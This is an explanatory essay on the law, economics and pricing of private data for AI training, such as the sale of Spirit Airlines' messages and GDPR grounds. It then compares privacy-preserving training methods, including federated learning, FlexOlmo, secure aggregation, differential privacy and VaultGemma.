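In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving vehicles and robots. In most of these fields, organisations publish few of their useful records, so the plan addresses a shortage of specialised data more than a shortage of Chinese prose. Unlike a private buyer, a government can order public bodies to contribute. It still has to protect patients' privacy and persuade rival firms to hand over valuable records, and the plan is too recent to show results.

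### Consent and purpose

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including an email written at work. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use this information. One is consent, which must be specific, informed and freely given, and which the person can withdraw at any time. Regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to a request from their employer, because refusing might have bad consequences for them.

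Developers more often rely on another ground, "legitimate interests". The developer must show that it has a lawful aim, that it needs the data for that aim, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the aim. Those people can object. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that this ground can sometimes justify training a model. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from relying on it to train AI on Europeans' public posts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed stating in law that AI developers can use this ground.

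Developers need an additional justification to use medical records, such as the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits research. This is one reason the records that could help a model most are among the hardest to obtain.

The GDPR also limits what an organisation may do with personal data it already holds. It must collect the data for a stated purpose and may reuse them only for a compatible one. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are, what people would expect and how the reuse might affect them. Suppose a flight attendant at a European airline writes to a manager about swapping a shift because of a sick child. The airline needs the message to run its rota. Selling the message to train an AI agent is a very different purpose, and bankruptcy does not make it compatible.

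In 2026 SpaceX, which makes the chatbot Grok, discussed buying customer records from defunct start-ups. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, raises the European objection that a defunct company cannot sell data it never had a right to. Even a well-meant transfer can break privacy rules. In 2017 Britain's privacy regulator ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had not adequately told patients how DeepMind would use their records.

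American law is looser, and no federal law gave Spirit's staff a say in the sale, as Novaknown points out. But the flight attendants' union objected in court, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the deal. Google then agreed to exclude health records, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary records and identity documents. It also agreed to let an independent assessor check the data after identities were removed, and never to try to re-identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

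Company records also contain trade secrets, some of which belong to other companies. The law protects a trade secret only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a firm that sells its archive may lose protection for its own methods. It may also breach promises to customers and suppliers whose prices and plans appear in its email. Experts face a similar limit. A former banker may teach a model how to value a company but may not pass on a former employer's confidential deals, and a developer can't easily tell which it is receiving.

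A seller may not control its own messages. McLaughlin and Palazzolo report in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that Salesforce, which owns Slack, has stopped other software firms from searching or storing Slack messages, even when the customers who wrote them agree. Buyers also often can't check a seller's rights. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of over 1,800 datasets, more than 70% of which lacked licence information.

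### Removing identities

Brokers answer the privacy objection by removing identities before the sale. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, meaning data that nobody could reasonably link back to a person. In *Your enterprise data can advance frontier AI*, Mercor offers to connect to a client's software, copy the chosen records once, and mask more than 60 types of identifier with fixed rules and a generative model. It claims the masked data falls outside most privacy law. SimpleClosure says its own process does not reduce the data's value for training.

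It is hard to satisfy both claims at once. If the seller deletes every name, a reader can't tell who asked for something and who did it. Replacing each name with a consistent code, such as "Person 17", fixes this but also links everything Person 17 wrote, so one message that reveals who they are identifies them as the author of all the others.

Ordinary details can also identify people. Spirit's employee records go back to August 1986. Suppose, for illustration, that the airline had five kinds of job and 20 airports, and that a message with the name removed still revealed its writer's kind of job, airport and the month they joined. These details would give about 48,000 combinations for 176,000 employee records, or fewer than four people per combination on average. The seller could remove the jobs, airports and dates as well, but an agent could then learn little about how an airline covers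 for a missing crew.

The Spirit auction hints at what this trade-off costs. Mercor was willing to raise its bid from $5.2 million to $7 million if it could receive the raw data and anonymise them itself, according to 快科技. A buyer that does its own anonymising can keep more of the data it wants, though Mercor may have had other reasons to pay more. Under Google's winning terms, a third party anonymises the data.

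Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, doubts that such promises can last. He told Smalley that every time someone copies, licenses or steals a dataset like this, somebody finds a way to connect the data points.

### What a record is worth

The reported prices differ enormously per token. The table combines them with rough token counts. The Reddit count comes from the run-out forecast's estimate of the site's size. The Spirit count assumes 50 words per email and seven tokens per chat message, and leaves out documents and code. The lawyer's count assumes typing 40 words a minute without a break.

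| Purchase | Price | Tokens | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit's messages, November count | $10 million | 123 billion | $80 |
| Reddit's archive, one year's access | $60 million | 0.6 trillion | $100 |
| Spirit's messages, August count | $10 million | 10 billion | $1,000 |
| A HarperCollins book | $2,500 | 125,000 | $20,000 |
| An hour of a lawyer's typing | $400 | 3,000 | $133,000 |

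Even the cheapest of these would be expensive as general training text. At Reddit's price, the 30 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 4 would cost $3 billion. At the lawyer's price, a trillion tokens would cost $133 billion. Developers can pay experts this much because they need little of what experts write. A lawyer can write one task and a grading guide, and a model can then attempt the task thousands of times.

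It is unclear whether company archives are worth their price. *MIT Technology Review* observed that no company has published a test comparing training on them with the alternatives. Nick Heiner of Surge, which builds practice environments for agents, says one company's Slack history can be worth more than another's Slack messages, email and calendars combined. Buyers can't judge an archive's value without reading it, but they have less reason to pay once they have read it.

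Pricing one owner's share of a combined dataset is even harder. Suppose two clinics hold records of the same disease. Either clinic's records alone raise a model's score by 10 points, and both together raise it by 12. Paying each clinic for what its records achieve alone would credit the two clinics with 20 points, more than the total gain, while paying each for what its records add to the other's would credit them with only 4.

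Jia and colleagues point to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each owner adds over every order in which the owners could join. Here each clinic adds 10 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so each gets credit for 6 of the 12 points. The exact calculation needs a score for every combination of owners. Twenty clinics have over a million combinations, and each could require another training run. Jia and colleagues suggest estimating the scores with small models trained on samples of the data. They have not built such a system and don't know whether the estimates would be accurate for every kind of data.

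### Copies and bargaining power

People who sell data keep the original but can't take back the buyer's copy. Google told app developers that its offer for their code was non-exclusive and that they would keep all their intellectual property. They could still sell the code to others, but they couldn't see what Google did with it or charge again when Google trained a new model. Jia and colleagues argue that one-off payments also leave the original owner with no reason to keep improving the data, maintain records of consent or watch for misuse.

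Each copy can also leak. Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of a data breach in 2026, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). An owner that sells its records therefore depends on the buyer's security as well as its own. A privacy failure can cost far more than the data. Meta paid $1.4 billion to settle a Texas case over biometric data, twice the total of the disclosed prices in Jia and colleagues' catalogue.

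Small data owners have little power to negotiate better terms because a few developers do much of the buying, and one person's posts or one clinic's files resemble many others. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that the "individual work of most creators isn’t valuable enough for it to matter". That is plausible for a single creator, but creators' combined work does matter, which is why the researcher Nick Vincent advocates collective bargaining over data. Jia and colleagues propose "data unions" that would assemble records for a particular task and share the proceeds, and they mention MIDATA, an existing health-data cooperative. They concede that prices for easily replaced data might still collapse. Spirit's flight attendants won no money, but they won limits on the sale that none of them could have got alone.

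Some data owners and researchers would rather not hand over a copy. If developers could train a model on records that stayed in the hospital, the hospital could charge for each use, refuse later uses and keep the raw notes off a buyer's servers. Wherever the records are kept, the hospital would still need a lawful purpose for the training and a fair way to divide the money with other hospitals.

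## Can a model learn from data that stays with its owners?

A hospital might let a developer train on its records without handing them over. Its managers would want to know whether any patient data leaves the building, what an outsider could infer from whatever does leave, how much accuracy the model loses under this arrangement, and whether the hospital can withdraw later. Researchers have developed several methods, and each handles some of these concerns well and others badly. Few people have tried them on large private collections.

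### Federated averaging

Federated learning began with phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed a way to train on the text and photos on people's phones without copying them to a data centre. Their method, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. A coordinator sends the current model to the owners.
2. Each owner trains the model for several steps on its own records.
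3. Each owner sends back an update, the amount by which each parameter changed.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, giving more weight to owners with more records, and adds the average to the model.

In a simple example, two hospitals train a model with a single parameter, currently set to 1.0. Each hospital's loss is the squared distance between the parameter and the value that best fits its own records. Each hospital takes two training steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

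| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 300 | 100 |
| Value that fits its records best | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Parameter after one step | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Parameter after two steps | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Update | +0.36 | −0.36 |

The average update is (300 × 0.36 − 100 × 0.36) ÷ 400 = 0.18, so the new value is 1.18. The best value on the pooled records would be 1.5. One round closes about a third of the distance, and after six rounds the parameter is within 0.04 of that value.

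Owners take several steps between exchanges because communication is the main constraint. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a method that synchronises after every step. But training separately for long stretches can move the model away from the one that pooled data would produce. Suppose hospital B's loss rises four times as steeply, so that the best value for the pooled records is 0.86. If each hospital trained to its own best value, the average would be 1.5 in every round, and the model would never get closer to 0.86.

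### Large models over slow connections

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Uploading one update of that size at 110 megabits a second takes 17 minutes. Ordinary training exchanges updates after every step, so the uploads for a run of 100,000 steps would take more than three years.

Federated training avoids most of this traffic. In *Photon*, Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model across sites in Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra, with a coordinator in England. Their system communicated 64 to 512 times less than standard distributed training. They compared the results with models trained centrally.

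| Parameters | Perplexity, centralised | Perplexity, federated | Loss, centralised | Loss, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 23.2 | 20.1 | 3.14 | 3.00 |
| 3 billion | 18.2 | 15.7 | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| 7 billion | 16.6 | 13.8 | 2.81 | 2.62 |

Surprisingly, the federated models did better. Sani and colleagues attribute this to combining small batches with high learning rates, a combination that made centralised training diverge. But the federated 7-billion-parameter run needed almost twice as much computing time as the centralised one to reach the same perplexity. It finished sooner only because the centralised run spent 97 hours communicating over a slow link, a delay that would mostly disappear inside a data centre. The results are stronger evidence that federated training does little harm to a model than that it improves one.

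Larger runs also compress the updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, with participants free to join and leave. Each participant trained for 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096. Each change took two bits for its value and 12 for its position, which shrank an update 146-fold, from 288 gigabytes in ordinary 32-bit numbers to about 2. Participants carried most of what they left out over to their next update. Each round took 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication.

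Google DeepMind and Pluralis Research have also published large distributed training runs. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) split Google's own chips into eight groups that trained separately and synchronised in the background. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used mostly consumer graphics cards on home and office internet connections.

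| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Who supplied the computers | Result against centralised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 participants at a time | 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B |
| Pluralis-8B (Agora) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 contributed machines | Loss within "a small margin" |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 1 trillion | Google | 69.8% on text benchmarks, against 70.1% |

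Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B in March 2026 as the largest run of its kind. By the 6ND rule it took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than Chinchilla and about 200 times less than Anthropic's limit for most of its 2026 models. The comparison with Llama 2 is loose because Meta trained that model on 2 trillion tokens of different text. Llama 2 also beat Covenant-72B on some other benchmarks, such as HellaSwag (84.3% to 80.6%). Douillard and colleagues made the cleanest comparison. Their largest dense model, with 9 billion parameters, also matched its centrally trained counterpart.

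These runs all show that separate groups can share computers, but not that they can share private data. Photon's participants held random slices of a public web collection, and Covenant-72B's coordinators assigned public web pages to participants. Real owners hold different kinds of data. For example, a children's hospital and a cancer clinic write very different notes.

Sani and colleagues tested this by giving each participant a single kind of text, such as scientific papers, encyclopedia articles or novels. Training went much as it had with identical mixtures when every participant took part in each round, but it was less steady when only a quarter or half did. In *GradualDiff-Fed* (2025), owners with different kinds of data reached an average perplexity of 19.2 when each trained alone, 16.8 with federated training and 15.4 when all the data were pooled, so federation closed about 63%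 of the gap. Many academic comparisons use tiny models, such as the federated models in *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), which had 16 million parameters.

Weak hardware is a further obstacle for a hospital or a law firm. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Owners with slower machines hold everyone up if the coordinator waits for them. Douillard and colleagues measured this with two generations of Google chips. When the coordinator waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. Not waiting raised that to 100%, but the average score on text benchmarks fell from 54.4% to 51.4%. A brief grace period for late updates kept the chips busy and raised the score to 55.3%.

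Avraham and colleagues went further and split the model itself into seven stages, so no machine had to hold all of it. Although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, the system still processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralised one. This solves the hardware problem but doesn't suit private records, because signals computed from each passage travel through strangers' machines.

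Federated averaging also gives an owner little power to withdraw. A hospital can skip later rounds, but the coordinator has already mixed the hospital's past updates into every parameter.

### A separate module for each owner

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI that avoids averaging by giving each data owner its own part. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few sub-networks, called experts, to process each token.

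They began by training an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text. Each owner would download this model, copy its expert layers and train only the copy on its own data, for 50 billion tokens in their experiments. The rest of the model stays frozen, including the public expert, which runs alongside the new one. The owner's expert therefore learns to work with the public expert, and so with any other expert trained the same way. Without this step, the merged model's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

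Each owner also trains one row of the router. The row is a list of numbers that describes the kind of text the owner's expert is good at. To merge the experts, the developer stacks the rows into one table. Each owner's row was trained alongside only the public expert's row, so Shi and colleagues subtract a small amount from each owner's score to keep the router from choosing private experts too often. The developer can then tune the router briefly on public text that resembles the owners' data.

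The main test used public text and three simulated owners, with mathematics, code and educational text.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| Best earlier method of merging separate models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Mixture-of-experts on pooled data, same compute but half the data | 46.3 |
| Mixture-of-experts on pooled data, all the data and twice the compute | 51.5 |

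FlexOlmo kept about three quarters of the gain from pooling all the data. With seven owners, the average score over 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the merged model. Shi and colleagues describe the improvement as 41%, but these averages give 24%. Mathematics and code, which the public model could hardly do, account for half of the improvement. The merged model takes more compute to run, since it uses 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters on each token, while the public model has 7 billion.

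An owner can withdraw by having its expert and router row deleted, which takes no retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and barely changed on other tasks. Deletion gives a strong guarantee because no other expert trained on that owner's data. But the owner has handed over the expert's parameters, and anybody who keeps a copy can go on using them.

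The simulated owners also had much more data than most real ones. An average health system in the Cosmos pool has about half a billion tokens, so training an expert for 50 billion tokens would mean a hundred passes over its records. The evidence on repetition suggests that such an expert would overfit badly. Small owners would have to train for less time or build one expert together.

### What updates and models can reveal

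A model update can reveal the records used to compute it, even if those records never leave the owner's building. Suppose a simple model predicts a risk score by multiplying a patient's age, weight and blood pressure by three parameters and adding the results. For a 70-year-old patient who weighs 82 kilograms and has a blood pressure of 140, the update is proportional to (70, 82, 140), so anyone who intercepts it and knows the patient's age can calculate the other two values. In a language model with a separate table for its input tokens, a training step on one passage produces gradients only for the rows of tokens in that passage, so the update can reveal which words the owner's text contains. Averaging over thousands of records obscures this information but does not guarantee privacy.

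The finished model can leak training data too. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, prompted models with the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten continuations per prompt from each model. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation matched at least 90% of the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model that had not trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
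| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| A dense model trained on the mathematics data | 1.6% |
| A test model trained for 100 epochs on a small dataset | 60% |

FlexOlmo considers the small leak acceptable for some owners and recommends extra protection for sensitive data. Even a 0.7% leak would be serious for patient notes, because 70 documents in 10,000 could mean 70 patients. The last row should especially concern small owners, because an average health system would need a hundred passes over its data to fill FlexOlmo's 50 billion tokens.

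### Secure aggregation and trusted hardware

Secure aggregation hides each owner's update from the coordinator. In the two-hospital example, the coordinator needs only the weighted total, 300 × 0.36 − 100 × 0.36 = 108 − 36 = 72. The hospitals privately agree on a random number, say 57. Hospital A adds it and sends 165, and hospital B subtracts it and sends −93. The coordinator can't work out either hospital's update from the figure it sent, but the two figures still add up to 72.

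With only two owners, hospital A can subtract its own 108 from the total and recover B's −36, so the method needs a larger group. The protocol also has to handle owners who drop out before sending their half of a mask. Secure aggregation barely reduces accuracy, but it prevents the coordinator from checking individual updates. Covenant-72B depended on such checks. A validator tested whether each submission lowered the loss and rejected bad ones. Sani and colleagues included secure aggregation as an option in Photon.

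Another approach uses trusted hardware to train the model inside a secure enclave, a sealed region of a chip whose contents the computer's operator can't read. The chip also signs a statement of exactly which program is running, a process called attestation. Owners can check the statement, then send encrypted records for the enclave to decrypt and train on. But the records leave the owners' premises, and the owners have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody finds a flaw in the design.

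OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* lists enclaves alongside methods that compute directly on encrypted or divided data. These techniques protect records while a computer is processing them, but they don't limit what the finished model reveals. An attacker could still extract a patient's note by prompting a model trained in a perfectly secure enclave.

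### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the finished model. Imagine two training runs that are identical except that one includes a certain person's record. A method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every possible set of outcomes,

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ.

The smaller ε is, the less a person's record can affect the trained model. δ is a tiny allowance for rare failures of this limit. The next table leaves out δ and shows the most an attacker who starts from even odds could learn about whether a person's record was in the training data.

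| ε | Factor e^ε | Attacker's highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.995% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do less well. The usual training method adds clipping and noise to each step. It first clips each record's gradient, the change to the model computed from that record, to a maximum length, so that even an unusual record can't move the model far. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). The method then averages the clipped gradients over the batch and adds random noise to every parameter.

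Private training needs huge batches and small models because of the noise. VaultGemma, Google's private model, has about a billion parameters. The noise in each parameter's average gradient had a standard deviation of 0.614 divided by the batch size, about 518,000 sequences. Over a billion parameters, this adds up to a random vector of length 0.04, which is small compared with an average gradient of length up to 1. With a batch of a thousand sequences and the same noise added to their sum, the random vector would have had a length of 19, far larger than the gradient. The length also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so noise is a bigger problem for larger models.

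### Scaling laws under privacy

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this noise worsens a model's performance. They trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, at 18 levels of noise and with none. From these runs they predicted the loss for any combination of model size, number of steps and noise. They then used standard privacy accounting to calculate how much noise a developer needs for a given ε, batch size and number of people. Each person contributed one passage of 512 tokens.

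The best private models were at least ten times smaller than the Chinchilla law predicts. For a compute budget of 10^22 FLOP and data from 100 million people, the best size was about 100 million parameters, against about 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, good runs used between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 under the Chinchilla rule. The ordinary training recipe produced very poor models at most privacy levels. Choosing the right model size, batch size and number of steps reached the same loss with 5 to 100 times less compute.

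Compute also stops helping at some point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss was close to its minimum at about 10^20 FLOP, with a model of 114 million parameters. To lower the loss further, a developer needs data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. With more people, each one is less likely to be in any given batch, so the developer can use larger batches at the same ε and spread the noise over more records. Doubling only the data or only the compute brought diminishing returns, while doubling both reduced the noise steadily. McKenna and colleagues estimate that a billion-parameter model would need data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10^23 FLOP.

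The Comet models were trained on medical records from 118 million patients, close to the 100 million in this example. If the law carried over to medical events, a private Comet with ε = 1 would do best at around a hundred million parameters, a tenth the size of the largest Comet model. An average health system in that pool has about 380,000 patients, far too few to train a useful model from scratch under the same guarantee. These estimates are rough because the law comes from small models trained on ordinary text.

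Even with the privacy guarantee weakened to ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against someone testing whether a record was in the data, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like the one for ε = 1 than the one for ordinary training.

### VaultGemma

Google used an updated version of these laws to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest open model trained privately from the start. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier model, Gemma 2, and its final loss was within 1% of the loss predicted using the laws.

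The run took 100,000 steps, each on about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. This comes to 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over the data, and about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Without privacy, the best model size for that compute under the Chinchilla rule would be about 50 billion parameters.

Sinha and colleagues report how much privacy reduces performance using benchmark scores rather than a difference in loss. They compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

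| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

They conclude that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 was trained with a newer recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. The loss is largest on trivia, which is consistent with how the method works, because a fact that appears in only a few passages looks much like a private detail. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss in longer answers. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2% for factual accuracy and Gemma 3 averaged 51.9%.

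VaultGemma seems to memorise very little of its training data. Google's team prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches, while every ordinary Gemma model showed some.

The formal guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10, and it protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. ε grows in proportion to the number of sequences a person contributes, so a patient whose notes fill ten sequences has a guarantee of only ε = 20, which is practically none. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times. A hospital would need a guarantee per patient, which requires more noise or data from more patients.

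It takes less compute to pretrain on public text in the ordinary way and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning on private records. McKenna and colleagues cite many studies in which this works well, though they leave its scaling laws for future work. Sinha and colleagues object that this approach leaves the pretraining data exposed, including personal details that people never meant to publish. That is a good reason for Google to protect its web data, but it matters less to a hospital that only wants to protect its own patients.

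### Attribution-based control

Even perfect privacy would leave owners with no say over what the finished model does. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* proposes letting owners decide how much to contribute to each prediction and letting users decide which owners to rely on for it. For example, a doctor asking about a rare drug reaction might choose three university hospitals as sources and exclude the open web. One of the hospitals might answer doctors but refuse the same question from an insurer.

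Ordinary training can't leave data with its owners because it adds every source's influence into the same parameters. OpenMined compares this to the sum 7, which could have come from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5, so the individual contributions can't be recovered. It proposes using shared parameters only for knowledge that appears everywhere, such as grammar and arithmetic, and keeping the rest in separate components or databases that each owner controls. Differential privacy would separate the two kinds of knowledge, since only patterns common to many sources survive the noise it adds.

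Parts of such a system already exist. OpenMined's main example is RETRO, a DeepMind model with 7.5 billion parameters that looks up passages in a database as it writes. OpenMined says RETRO matched GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. An owner of such a database could refuse a query or delete a record at any time, because the facts are stored outside the model. FlexOlmo also keeps sources separate, but whoever runs the model decides which sources it uses.

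The complete system is still a proposal, despite the claim in the paper's title that existing techniques can solve the problem. OpenMined concedes that three assumptions need testing: that a network can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge, that the specific part can be divided by owner, and that the parts can be combined efficiently. FlexOlmo supports the last two, but it was tested with seven simulated owners rather than thousands of hospitals and firms.

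Lookups also leak information, because a score for how closely a query matches a record reveals something about the record. *ScoreShield* (2026) added noise to these scores. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters answered about 55% of questions correctly with ordinary lookups, against 46% for the baseline. With noise for ε = 1 or 10, it answered about 40% correctly, so the lookups made it less accurate than the baseline. Accuracy returned to between 52% and 55% only at ε = 100, where the privacy guarantee is almost meaningless.

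### Choosing and combining methods

The table sets the methods against the hospital's four questions.

| Method | Do records leave the owner? | What can leak | Accuracy lost | Can the owner withdraw? | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | No, only updates | Records, through updates or the finished model | Little with similar data, more with unlike data | From future rounds only | 7 billion parameters; 72 billion with related methods |
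| FlexOlmo | No, only a trained expert | About 1% of documents in one test | A quarter of the gain from pooling | Yes, if every copy of the expert is gone | 37 billion |
| Secure aggregation | No, only masked updates | Totals and the finished model | Almost none | From future rounds only | An option in Photon |
| Trusted hardware | Yes, encrypted | The finished model, or flaws in the chip | Almost none | From future runs only | Unclear |
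| Differential privacy | Depends on the method it accompanies | Very little about each protected unit | About five years of progress | From future runs only | 1 billion |
| Attribution-based control | Depends on the design | Whatever the answers contain | Unknown | Yes, for each prediction | Parts only |

A hospital would probably need to combine several methods. Federated averaging keeps the records in place, secure aggregation hides each hospital's update, and differential privacy limits what the model reveals about the records. Secure aggregation also reduces the noise that differential privacy requires. If 310 health systems each added enough noise to protect their own update alone, the total noise would be √310, or about 18, times what the pooled model needs. With secure aggregation, nobody sees any individual update, so each system can add only a small share of the noise the pooled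 model needs.

Some of these methods conflict. Masks hide bad updates as well as good ones. They also make it harder for owners to send only their largest changes, because each owner would pick different positions. The 72-billion-parameter run depended on that kind of compression. FlexOlmo's experts can use differential privacy without these complications because each owner trains alone, but the noise then reduces accuracy more because each owner has far fewer records.
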